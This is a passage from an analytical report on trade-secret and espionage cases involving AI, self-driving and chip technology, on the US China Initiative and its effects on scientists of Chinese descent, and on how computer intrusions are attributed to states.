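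Apple engineer Xiaolang Zhang resigned in 2018 after a trip to China and told the company that he planned to join XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker. Apple's investigators found that he had downloaded confidential files and taken equipment from a laboratory. FBI agents arrested him that July at San Jose airport before he could board a flight to China. XPeng said it had no indication that he had passed on Apple's information. Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

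Agents arrested Jizhong Chen in January 2019, also shortly before a planned flight to China. Prosecutors alleged that he had photographed Apple's work area and kept thousands of its files on a personal computer while applying for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. Chen said he was travelling to see his sick father, and he pleaded not guilty.

Weibao Wang left Apple in 2018. Prosecutors allege that he had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company months before he resigned, and that he took large amounts of source code and other files. When agents searched his home that June, he told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to Guangzhou the same night. The Justice Department announced six theft charges against him in May 2023. By then he was in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

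The longest prison sentence in a self-driving case went to someone who took secrets to an American company. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving programme who later joined Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and was sentenced to 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He also had to pay about $756,000 in restitution, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. As his case shows, engineers have strong commercial reasons to take such files even when no foreign country is involved, so a Chinese employer or a flight to China is weak evidence that a state was involved.

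### Chip files and Iran

In February 2026 prosecutors in California charged three Silicon Valley engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets about computer processors. The engineers allegedly moved hundreds of files to personal accounts and devices, and some of the material allegedly reached Iran. Prosecutors also accused them of photographing computer screens, which does not create the kind of transfer records that helped Google reconstruct what Ding had done.

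The charges are conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors can prove all of them without showing that Iran's government asked for the files or would benefit from them. The processors are mainly for phones, so the case is less relevant to AI development than Ding's, but it extends the public record to a country other than China.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. On 9 October FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025.

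Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near it on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone listening to such conversations could learn a developer's strategy and unpublished ideas without touching its computer network. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, the technology news site TechSpot reported in October.

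Alfozan pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge names no foreign government or company as the intended recipient, and prosecutors could prove it without showing that anyone else was involved. In announcing the arrest, the director of national intelligence talked about protecting American technology "from foreign threats", and the head of the FBI called this one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Those remarks and Alfozan's nationality are not evidence that he was recording for Saudi Arabia or any other state. Someone might also record executives for a competitor, a journalist or an investor.

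### Who reaches a courtroom

| Accused | Material | Alleged beneficiary | State link alleged in the charges | State link proved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI chip and data-centre documents | Himself, Zhisuan and Chinese state bodies | Yes | No | Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage; a year minus a day in prison; appealing |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Apple's self-driving car files and equipment | Himself or a Chinese carmaker | No | No | Pleaded guilty; 120 days in prison |
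| Jizhong Chen | Apple's self-driving car files and photographs | Himself or a Chinese self-driving company | No | Not needed for the charge | Charged in 2019; pleaded not guilty |
| Weibao Wang | Apple's self-driving source code and files | Himself or a Chinese-owned employer | No | Not needed for the charge | Left for China in 2018; charges announced in 2023 |
| Three Silicon Valley engineers | Processor designs from Google and others | Themselves or others; some files allegedly reached Iran | No espionage charge | Not needed for the charges | Charged in February 2026 |
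| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Conversations in an OpenAI conference room | None named in the charge | No | Not needed for the charge | Arrested in October 2026; pleaded not guilty |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car files | Himself or Uber | No | No | Pleaded guilty; 18 months in prison; pardoned |

A trial can establish facts more reliably than an agency statement or security report. The evidence at Ding's trial included dated uploads, emails and business plans, and his lawyers could question the people who interpreted them. As a result, the public can tell which documents he took, how he got them past Google's monitoring and when he first sought state customers. This level of detail was needed to show that the espionage charge relied on evidence from the wrong months.

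Prosecutors choose charges they think they can prove, so the absence of an espionage charge does not mean investigators have ruled out a state's involvement. Evidence of an order from a foreign official would often be on a server or phone abroad, or come only from an intelligence source the government does not want to expose in court. Trials also reveal little about what happened to the information afterwards, because a jury can convict someone of theft without deciding whether a foreign laboratory ever used the files.

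The people who reach court are also atypical. Ding copied files for almost a year, and Google discovered the uploads only after he had advertised himself as a chief executive on a stage in Beijing. Chhabria's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. An engineer with professional help from an intelligence service would probably avoid such publicity. If so, court cases overrepresent amateurs relative to professional spies, and nobody can estimate the number of undetected thefts from the number of trials.

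Suspects are also easier to bring to trial if agents reach them before they leave the country. Zhang and Chen were still in the United States when agents came to arrest them, and the FBI searched Ding's home a day before he was due to leave. Wang got away, so the evidence against him has not been tested at trial. Foreign organisations are even harder to bring to court, as the abandoned Pangang case showed.

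## Theft of chip and chipmaking technology

Courts have heard many more cases about stolen chip technology than about stolen AI models or training methods. AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies know how to make them. Export controls have made that knowledge more valuable to China, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a product has more reason to pay someone who knows how to make it. Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and of the machines that make them. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

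### What a recipe is worth

A factory makes chips by adding thin layers of material to a silicon disc, called a wafer, and removing parts of each layer. Thieves take the process recipe, which lists the steps in order, with the machine and conditions for each. Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM, a computer's working memory, has more than 600 steps. Thieves also take circuit layouts, test results, machine settings and design rules, which set limits such as how close together two wires can be.

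A stolen recipe saves years of failed experiments, but the thief still has to get the factory working. Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 600 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, almost half the chips would fail, and if each ruined one in a hundred, only about one chip in 400 would work. Two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, so engineers have to keep adjusting them until enough chips work. The recipe is also of little use to a company that cannot buy the machines it was written for.

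### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, wanted to make DRAM and hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop the technology. UMC, which made chips designed by other companies, had no experience with DRAM. In 2018 American prosecutors charged both companies, along with three former employees of the American memory maker Micron, with conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets for Jinhua's benefit.

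UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. UMC stressed that prosecutors had dropped the allegation of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft* lists the facts UMC admitted. UMC had hired Stephen Chen from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. Chen recruited two more Micron engineers, who brought confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron's material on one engineer's computer, Chen approved two off-network laptops so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. One of the engineers used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules. Chen later became president of Jinhua and ran its memory factory.

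Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. She found that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, Bloomberg reported. Prosecutors had to prove what Jinhua itself had done, because UMC's plea showed only what UMC's employees had done. Jinhua's link to the state was easy to prove, since the Chinese government owned the company. Chesney ruled orally, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024), so her reasoning is harder to study than that of most judges in this field.

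The American government had already punished Jinhua by putting it on an export blacklist in 2018, which cut the company off from American chipmaking machines while it was fitting out a factory complex that cost about $6 billion. The blacklisting probably did Jinhua more harm than a conviction would have.

### Hao Zhang and the radio filters

Hao Zhang is the clearest example of an engineer convicted in an American court of stealing chip technology to benefit a state body. He worked at Skyworks, an American chip company, and his associate Wei Pang worked at its competitor Avago. Both made filters that let a phone pick out one radio frequency among many. Prosecutors charged the two men and four others in 2015, alleging they had taken recipes, source code and design layouts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the secrets allowed Tianjin University to equip a modern filter factory and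 win contracts from commercial and military customers.

Judge Edward Davila convicted Zhang in 2020, also without a jury, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He found that Zhang meant to start a business in China with the stolen information and knew that it would benefit Chinese state instrumentalities, including the university (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*). The men had become professors there in 2009, partly because they promised to start a laboratory. The university knew about the secrets they brought and advised them on patent applications. One of its subsidiaries became a partner in their company.

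Zhang, like Linwei Ding, wanted to make money, but the timing of Zhang's thefts helped the prosecution. They ran from 2010 to 2015, after the university had hired him. In Ding's case, the documents about state customers came months after the copying he was charged with.

### Taiwan

TSMC's 2-nanometre process is its most advanced in production. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed logins from colleagues who did not know what he was doing and sent Chen Li-ming more photographs, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026).

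Chen Li-ming wanted the material to help Tokyo Electron win orders from TSMC. In April 2026 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison; the judge found that he had mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work (WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). Chen Wei-chieh received six years, and two engineers then employed by TSMC received three and two years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million. The company said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found it was involved as an organisation. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July.

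Prosecutors used the National Security Act in this case because the secrets were on Taiwan's list of core technologies and the engineers allegedly obtained them for use abroad. The longest of these sentences is more than six times as long as Zhang's, though the theft benefited a supplier from a friendly country.

In July 2026 prosecutors brought their first case under the Act over an alleged attempt to take core chip technology to China. They accused a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, of copying 21 confidential documents to impress Chinese investors in a planned company that would analyse chip materials. His alleged partner, Ding Xiaohu, held a Hong Kong passport. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* reports that, according to investigators, Ding was building a spy network in Taiwan on the instructions of a Chinese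 military office in Nanning. Ding died during the investigation, so no court will test the accusation against him directly. Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* reports that TSMC noticed the copying and recovered the documents before anyone could use them in China.

The following month, prosecutors in New Taipei charged a former senior engineer at the memory maker Nanya with secretly filming confidential information. They allege he wanted a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*, 2026). That motive would be commercial even if the employer were state-owned.

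### South Korea

The largest group of Korean cases concerns Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM recipe and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory maker in Hefei, China. Investigators discovered the theft in 2022, when they searched a server and found a presentation file with photographs of the recipe. They had been investigating a separate leak of chipmaking-machine technology involving a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, who had run development at CXMT.

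A court first sentenced Kim to seven years, which an appeals court reduced to six. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts had treated separate offences as one. In April 2026 Kim received six years and four months, according to Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

Prosecutors later charged ten more people. One of them, a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon, was sentenced to seven years in April 2026 and then confessed on appeal. In October an appeals court sentenced a former Samsung employee in the case, apparently Jeon, to five years. Six others are on trial together, and prosecutors have asked for sentences of three to fifteen years. One defendant's lawyer says that no email, message or file record connects his client with the documents. Another says that his client drew only the first 309 of 615 steps and that nobody tested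 the drawings in production. The court plans to give its verdict on 17 February 2027 (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*).

Smaller cases have ended in shorter sentences. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean competitor. The employee had leaked secrets about camera sensors while looking for work at Chinese companies, including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit (Wang 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). In June the Daejeon High Court sentenced a researcher who had planned a joint venture with a Chinese firm after missing a promotion to two and a half years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Researchers Who Leaked Semiconductor Technology to China After Missing Promotion*.

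### ASML and the Netherlands

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In the best-known theft from ASML, employees in California took software to a start-up called XTAL. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019. When a Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government, ASML's chief executive rejected the idea of a national conspiracy and blamed a handful of employees who wanted to enrich themselves. In February 2023 the company disclosed that a former employee in China had taken confidential technical data, but it did not accuse China's government of involvement.

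In the Dutch case with the clearest foreign beneficiary, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison in July 2025 for sending confidential chip information to a contact in Russia. The engineer had worked at ASML and at the Dutch chipmaker NXP. The judges convicted him of breaking sanctions, which forbid such help to anyone in Russia, so they did not need to decide whether his contact worked for the Russian state.

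### Intrusions into chip companies

Hackers can take chip files without recruiting an employee. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera, a group that security researchers link to China, had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020 and had looked for chip designs. NXP said the intrusion had caused no material damage. The hackers had access for more than two years, much longer than most insiders have between first copying files and resigning.

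In July 2025 the security firm Proofpoint reported that three groups it considers aligned with China had sent spear phishing messages to Taiwanese chip companies and their suppliers between March and June, in some cases posing as graduates looking for work. One group approached financial analysts who follow the Taiwanese chip industry. Such analysts may know about orders, prices and factory plans, which would help a government judge how well its own industry is doing. China's embassy in Washington responded that China opposes all cyberattacks and is also a victim of them. It is not publicly known whether any of the attempts succeeded.

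### Did Samsung's recipe improve CXMT's chips?

CXMT is the best public case for judging whether a stolen chip recipe helped a chipmaker. The company was new in 2016 and had no earlier chips to compare with its later ones, so any judgment has to rely on its development work.

Former Samsung engineers had first tried to write an 18-nanometre recipe for CXMT from memory, but Jeon testified that the result was poor. In September 2016 an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on Samsung's process, copied details of it by hand onto 12 sheets of paper before leaving the company. After he joined CXMT, his colleagues quickly completed all 615 steps and hardly changed their order afterwards, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The sheets can hardly have contained complete instructions for that many steps, but they were probably so useful because their readers had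 made Samsung's chips and needed only the details they had forgotten. Park is in China and subject to an Interpol notice.

Jeon's evidence has weaknesses. He denied everything at his first trial and confessed when he was hoping for a shorter sentence. Jeon, whose job had been to estimate equipment costs, told the court he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT had made a "one-pass" investment of 1.5 trillion won in 2018. 채 describes this as ordering all the machines for a full production line at once, which would be reckless with an unproven recipe. But 진 describes a one-pass line as the minimum equipment needed for development and trial production. A company still unsure of its recipe might well buy that, which would make Jeon's inference much weaker.

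Most of the other defendants say they did not know anyone had brought in the recipe illegally, and that engineers from Samsung had pooled their experience. Their shared experience could explain part of CXMT's progress. Some of these engineers earned three to five times their Samsung salaries and stayed for four to six years, and in that time they could have solved many problems without stolen files. CXMT also had money from the city of Hefei, and it has said that it built on documents and patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

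Prosecutors say that an internal CXMT plan called Project Hefei set a target of 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*). Even with the recipe, CXMT did not begin mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, seven years after Samsung had developed it. It was the fourth company in the world to mass-produce such DRAM and now has about 10% of the DRAM market. Its revenue has risen steeply in 2026, but AI data centres have caused a worldwide memory shortage that raises every memory maker's prices.

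The stolen details probably shortened the time CXMT needed to develop its 18-nanometre process, since the recipe improved soon after Park arrived. Nobody can say by how many years, because Park brought his own skill as well as his notes. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. That figure depends on a guess about how much CXMT would have sold without the notes.

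Korean authorities also say the leak helped prepare the way for Chinese HBM, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so a better DRAM process would help. CXMT would still have had to learn how to stack and connect the chips, which the DRAM recipe does not cover.

### How often courts found a state behind the theft

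| Case | Alleged recipient | Outcome | Did a court find a link to a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMC (United States) | Fujian Jinhua, state-owned | Guilty plea, $60 million fine | No; prosecutors dropped the espionage charge |
| Fujian Jinhua (United States) | Itself | Acquitted in 2024 | No; prosecutors did not prove the theft |
| Hao Zhang (United States) | His own company and Tianjin University | 18 months | Yes |
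| TSMC 2-nanometre process (Taiwan) | Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit | Two to ten years, final in 2026 | No; commercial motive |
| TSMC deputy manager (Taiwan) | A planned company in China | Indicted in July 2026 | Prosecutors allege one |
| Kim and Jeon (South Korea) | CXMT | Six years and four months for Kim; apparently five for Jeon | Not needed for the charges |
| SK Hynix employee (South Korea) | HiSilicon and other Chinese companies | 18 months, upheld in 2026 | Not needed for the charges |
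| Former ASML and NXP engineer (Netherlands) | A contact in Russia | Three years | Not needed for the charge |

Zhang's case is the only one of these in which a court found that the thief knew he was benefiting a state body, but the judge did not find that an official had ordered the theft. Commercial motives are much more common in the judgments. Engineers wanted a higher salary, a company of their own or a better record at work. One of the longest sentences went to a man who was helping a Japanese supplier.

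The difference between countries comes partly from their laws. Korean courts have had no reason to examine who finances CXMT, because the charges do not depend on it. An American jury might have decided that Hefei's funding made CXMT a foreign instrumentality, which would make the same theft economic espionage.

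## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The Justice Department counted Hao Zhang's prosecution over phone filters as part of its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The programme began as a drive against trade-secret theft but became best known for prosecuting university scientists on charges other than theft.

### What the department set up

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, saying that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly. John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, led it with a senior FBI official, five U.S. attorneys and other department leaders. The department's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals. The first was to identify the most important trade-secret cases, give them enough resources and finish them quickly.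 Others concerned unregistered foreign agents, foreign investment, telecommunications suppliers and bribery by Chinese companies.

Another goal was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China was co-opting into transferring technology. Eileen Guo, a journalist who investigated the initiative, says in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* that officials feared researchers were taking home small pieces of information that meant little separately but together gave the Chinese state an advantage. On that view, almost any undisclosed tie to a Chinese university could be worth investigating.

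By August 2021 the Department of Justice had brought or resolved nine economic espionage cases and seven trade-secret cases since the initiative's launch, according to department emails released later. It had also brought 12 cases of alleged fraud against universities or funding agencies. Bloomberg examined 50 cases that the department had brought or unsealed since the launch and listed on its website. In 38% of them the defendants were researchers or professors accused of fraud or visa fraud, and only 20% involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

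Disclosure offences are usually easier to prove than theft. Prosecutors need a form, a foreign contract that the form leaves out and evidence that the omission was deliberate, but they don't have to show that anything secret was passed on. Guo says that some academics whom investigators first suspected of passing information to China later pleaded guilty to tax fraud or false statements. Andrew Lelling, one of the five prosecutors in the original working group, told her that he regarded such pleas as successes. The pleas show dishonesty, but they don't show that any technology reached China.

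### How an undeclared post became a fraud charge

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, also worked at Beijing University of Technology. American law restricts NASA's funding of joint work with China, and NASA applied the restriction to Chinese universities. A university that wants NASA funding must assure the agency that it will comply.

Prosecutors argued that Hu had hidden his Beijing post from his university by omitting it from a university form, and that the university had therefore unknowingly given NASA a false assurance. They charged him with making false statements and, because NASA then paid for the research, with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception. These federal charges carried a possible prison sentence of many years.

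Hu was the first academic to go on trial under the initiative. The FBI admitted at the trial in June 2021 that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). The jury could not agree on any of the six counts. The government wanted a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him. Varlan found that the disclosure rules were confusing and that some of the government's evidence showed Hu was not hiding his work in China. He saw no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA about what it was paying for.

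Officials later told Guo that a single FBI agent was at fault rather than the initiative. Hu's lawyer blamed the instruction to look for Chinese economic espionage, which he said had led the FBI to invent a crime. The University of Tennessee cut ties with Hu soon after he was charged but took him back in 2022.

### Chen, Lieber and Tao

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021 and accused of grant fraud for failing to tell the Energy Department about ties to China. His colleagues protested almost immediately, The Wire China reported. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them he had not been required to disclose those ties. Chen wrote afterwards that the department "should have spoken up when it counted", according to the American Institute of Physics.

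Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, is the best example of a disclosure case that held up in court. According to Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative*, investigators asked him directly whether he had taken part in a Chinese talent programme, and he denied it. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of false statements and tax offences, including failing to report a Chinese bank account. He was sentenced to the two days he had already spent in prison and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen with Tsinghua University, one of China's leading universities.

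Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was accused of concealing a post at Fuzhou University from his employer and two funding agencies. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022. Robitzski reports in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* that the trial judge threw out three of the convictions that September. An appeals court reversed the last one in July 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that his false statement could have affected any funding decision.

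None of the four men worked mainly on AI, and prosecutors charged none of them with stealing a trade secret. Lieber lied when asked a direct question, but the cases against Hu and Chen depended on rules that the agencies had not made clear.

### Counting the cases

In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of the initiative's cases that Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao had compiled. Aloe started with the press releases on the department's China Initiative web page, identified the people in them and looked up their court files. The reporters then added cases that the page left out, such as Chen's, and cases that officials had removed from it.

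A December 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review found 77 China Initiative cases with more than 150 defendants. Nineteen of the cases included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

Many of the initiative's defendants were still awaiting trial, and others, such as the Chinese military hackers accused of breaking into the credit agency Equifax, will probably never appear in an American court. The low conviction rate in the database therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the cases failed. It also can't be compared directly with the usual conviction rate for federal white-collar prosecutions, about nine in ten, which counts only finished cases.

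The 90% figure does not prove profiling either. A programme aimed at China's government will find many suspects with family or professional ties to China, even if investigators are fair. Testing for bias requires knowing whether investigators treated other scientists with similar undeclared posts the same way. The lawyer Andrew Kim reported racial disparities in Economic Espionage Act prosecutions from 1996 to 2020. But Kim had to infer race mostly from names, as MIT Technology Review explains, and his study did not cover grant fraud, the charge that caused most of the controversy.

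The department's former spokesman Marc Raimondi objected to the emphasis on economic espionage charges. When a reporter mentioned an early count that found such charges in 17 of 75 cases, he replied that the initiative had never been limited to that offence. He compared it to a ransomware task force, which would also count a money-laundering charge against a member of a ransomware gang. His reply is fair, because several of the initiative's ten goals had nothing to do with theft, but it doesn't explain why so much of the effort went into cases about grant forms.

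The department also said that its web page was meant to be comprehensive but that the people who compiled it had made mistakes. It called Chen's absence "a simple oversight". The page also included a man accused of financing a turtle-smuggling ring. Raimondi recommended removing that case on the day he spoke to the reporter, and his former colleagues revised the page within ten days.

The reporters found that the department had deleted 17 cases with 39 defendants and added two. The department called this standard practice. Officials had told the *Washington Post* that they did not want to publicise allegations after a dismissal. This was considerate towards the accused, but anyone who used the revised page to judge the initiative would miss many of its failures. The original press releases stayed online, with notes about the dismissals and Hu's acquittal.

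The deleted cases included several that prosecutors had dropped in July 2021, all against researchers accused of hiding links to China's military. One defendant had allegedly destroyed a hard drive while the FBI was investigating a possible transfer of sensitive software to China.

The department's own figures have a similar problem. In August 2021 it counted four convictions in academic fraud cases, including those of a married couple whom it left off its list of China cases. The couple had spent university and grant money on themselves, and a senior official wrote in an email that this conduct "did not implicate any national security concerns".

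Nobody outside the government knows how many people the FBI investigated. The Justice Department said it kept no count of the investigations it closed without charges. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had contacted universities about 226 scientists by October 2021, Aloe said, far more than prosecutors ever charged.

### Effects on scientists of Chinese descent

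*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, which drew 1,304 replies between December 2021 and March 2022. According to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), 72% of respondents felt unsafe and more than a third felt unwelcome. About 45% avoided applying for federal grants and 61% had considered leaving the country, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

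Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group of other scientists. It also took place during the pandemic, when attacks on Asian Americans had increased, so the initiative was probably not the only reason people felt unsafe. Two of the survey's authors chaired a committee at the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative. This connection is a reason to examine the questions and sample closely, but it isn't enough to dismiss the answers.

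The same study used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists of Chinese descent moved after starting their careers in the United States. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Actual moves are better evidence than stated intentions, but an address does not show why someone moved. Departures had been rising before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering good salaries and laboratories. Most of the scientists still intended to stay.

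*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the NIH's investigations, which began in 2018 and were separate from the initiative, although some led to prosecutions. Using publication records from 2010 to 2021, it found that the investigations reduced scientists' productivity. It compared researchers who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries, which helps to rule out causes that affected everyone, such as the pandemic. The study covers medical research, so the effect may be larger or smaller in computer science. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that the government's actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

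The study closest to AI provides much weaker evidence. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had started their first faculty post since 2018, which the study treats as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But it also reports that the cumulative number of these professors had grown by around 10% a year since 2000. At that rate, about 49% would have started their first faculty post in the past seven years even if nobody had left. The study also can't measure how many left, because it only includes professors who are still in the country.

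### Deterrence and damage

Supporters of the initiative can point out that about 80% of the Department of Justice's economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade-secret cases have some link to China (Department of Justice, 2021). Supporters can also argue that companies and universities had been careless, and that highly publicised prosecutions made them check who was paying their staff. Funding agencies need honest disclosures to tell whether a researcher has promised the same work to someone else. Any deterrent effect would be hard to see in statistics, because there is no record of people deciding not to copy a file.

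The initiative almost certainly made people more aware of the risks. It is much less clear whether it deterred theft, because nobody knows how many thefts there were before or after 2018. The department said it had enforced the same laws and applied the same standard of proof long before the initiative. If so, it would probably have prosecuted the most serious thieves anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer staff.

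Critics say the government looked first for people with Chinese ties and then for crimes. Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that prosecutors turned employment and administrative matters into crimes. They trace the problem to 2015, when the government wrongly accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sharing a sensitive device with China. Hu's case fits their description well. The loss of talent may also have helped China directly, because scientists who move there can legally take decades of experience with them. Even a small part of the rise in departures could have transferred more know-how than the academics on trial were accused of passing on.

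The evidence that the initiative did harm is stronger than the evidence that it deterred espionage, although none of the studies isolates the initiative's effect. The objections apply much more strongly to the disclosure cases than to the prosecutions for theft and hacking, which even the reporters who built the database considered legitimate work for the Justice Department.

### Closure and attempts at revival

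On 23 February 2022, Matthew Olsen, who had taken over the National Security Division, ended the initiative. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that grouping cases under the initiative's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with Chinese ties to a different standard. He folded the work into a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

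Olsen said his review had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). This is only limited evidence that agents had chosen their suspects fairly, because he described the review as forward-looking, and it was mainly about whether the initiative still suited the department's needs.

Academic cases changed the most. Olsen's division would now supervise them and consider whether a researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered to the funder and whether national or economic security was at stake. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face charges. Hu's and Chen's cases would probably have failed these tests. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022) predicted that the more serious work would continue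 without the name.

Within days, Republican senator Grassley (2022) objected in a letter to Olsen. In another letter, Senator Cassidy's office complained that the department had ended a critical programme because of a perception. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme under a new name, but it did not become law. Opponents wrote to congressional leaders that year, warning of a "chilling effect on scientific inquiry" (Senator Hirono's office, 2024).

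Some lawyers believe the initiative has since returned without its name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who helped defend Chen, said in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Seth (2026) reports in *'China Initiative 2.0'* that agents had searched the homes of some of these researchers or stopped them at the border, but that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher hears from people who need a lawyer, so he is well placed to notice an increase but cannot measure it. The department abandoned the Pangang trial a few weeks later, so its enforcement has not become tougher in every respect.

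## Computer intrusions and how they are attributed to states

Like the Chinese officers accused of hacking Equifax, most people who break into foreign networks for a government will probably never face a jury. The public learns about such intrusions mainly from victims, security companies and intelligence agencies, which can rarely see who carried them out and have to infer it from traces. Attribution is the judgement that a particular state or group was behind an act.

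### The clues

Investigators usually start by working out which intrusions are the work of the same group. Attackers mostly reach their victims through servers they have rented or hijacked, so when the same server appears in two break-ins, the same people may have carried out both. This clue is weaker than it used to be, because a single address can serve more than one group. In 2024 the American security company Mandiant reported that several groups it links to China were sharing relay networks of hijacked devices run by outside operators.

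Malicious software can help identify its makers because programmers reuse their own code and sometimes leave comments or settings in their native language. A program is strong evidence of a group's involvement if it has been found only in that group's intrusions, but it is hardly any evidence if anyone can download it.

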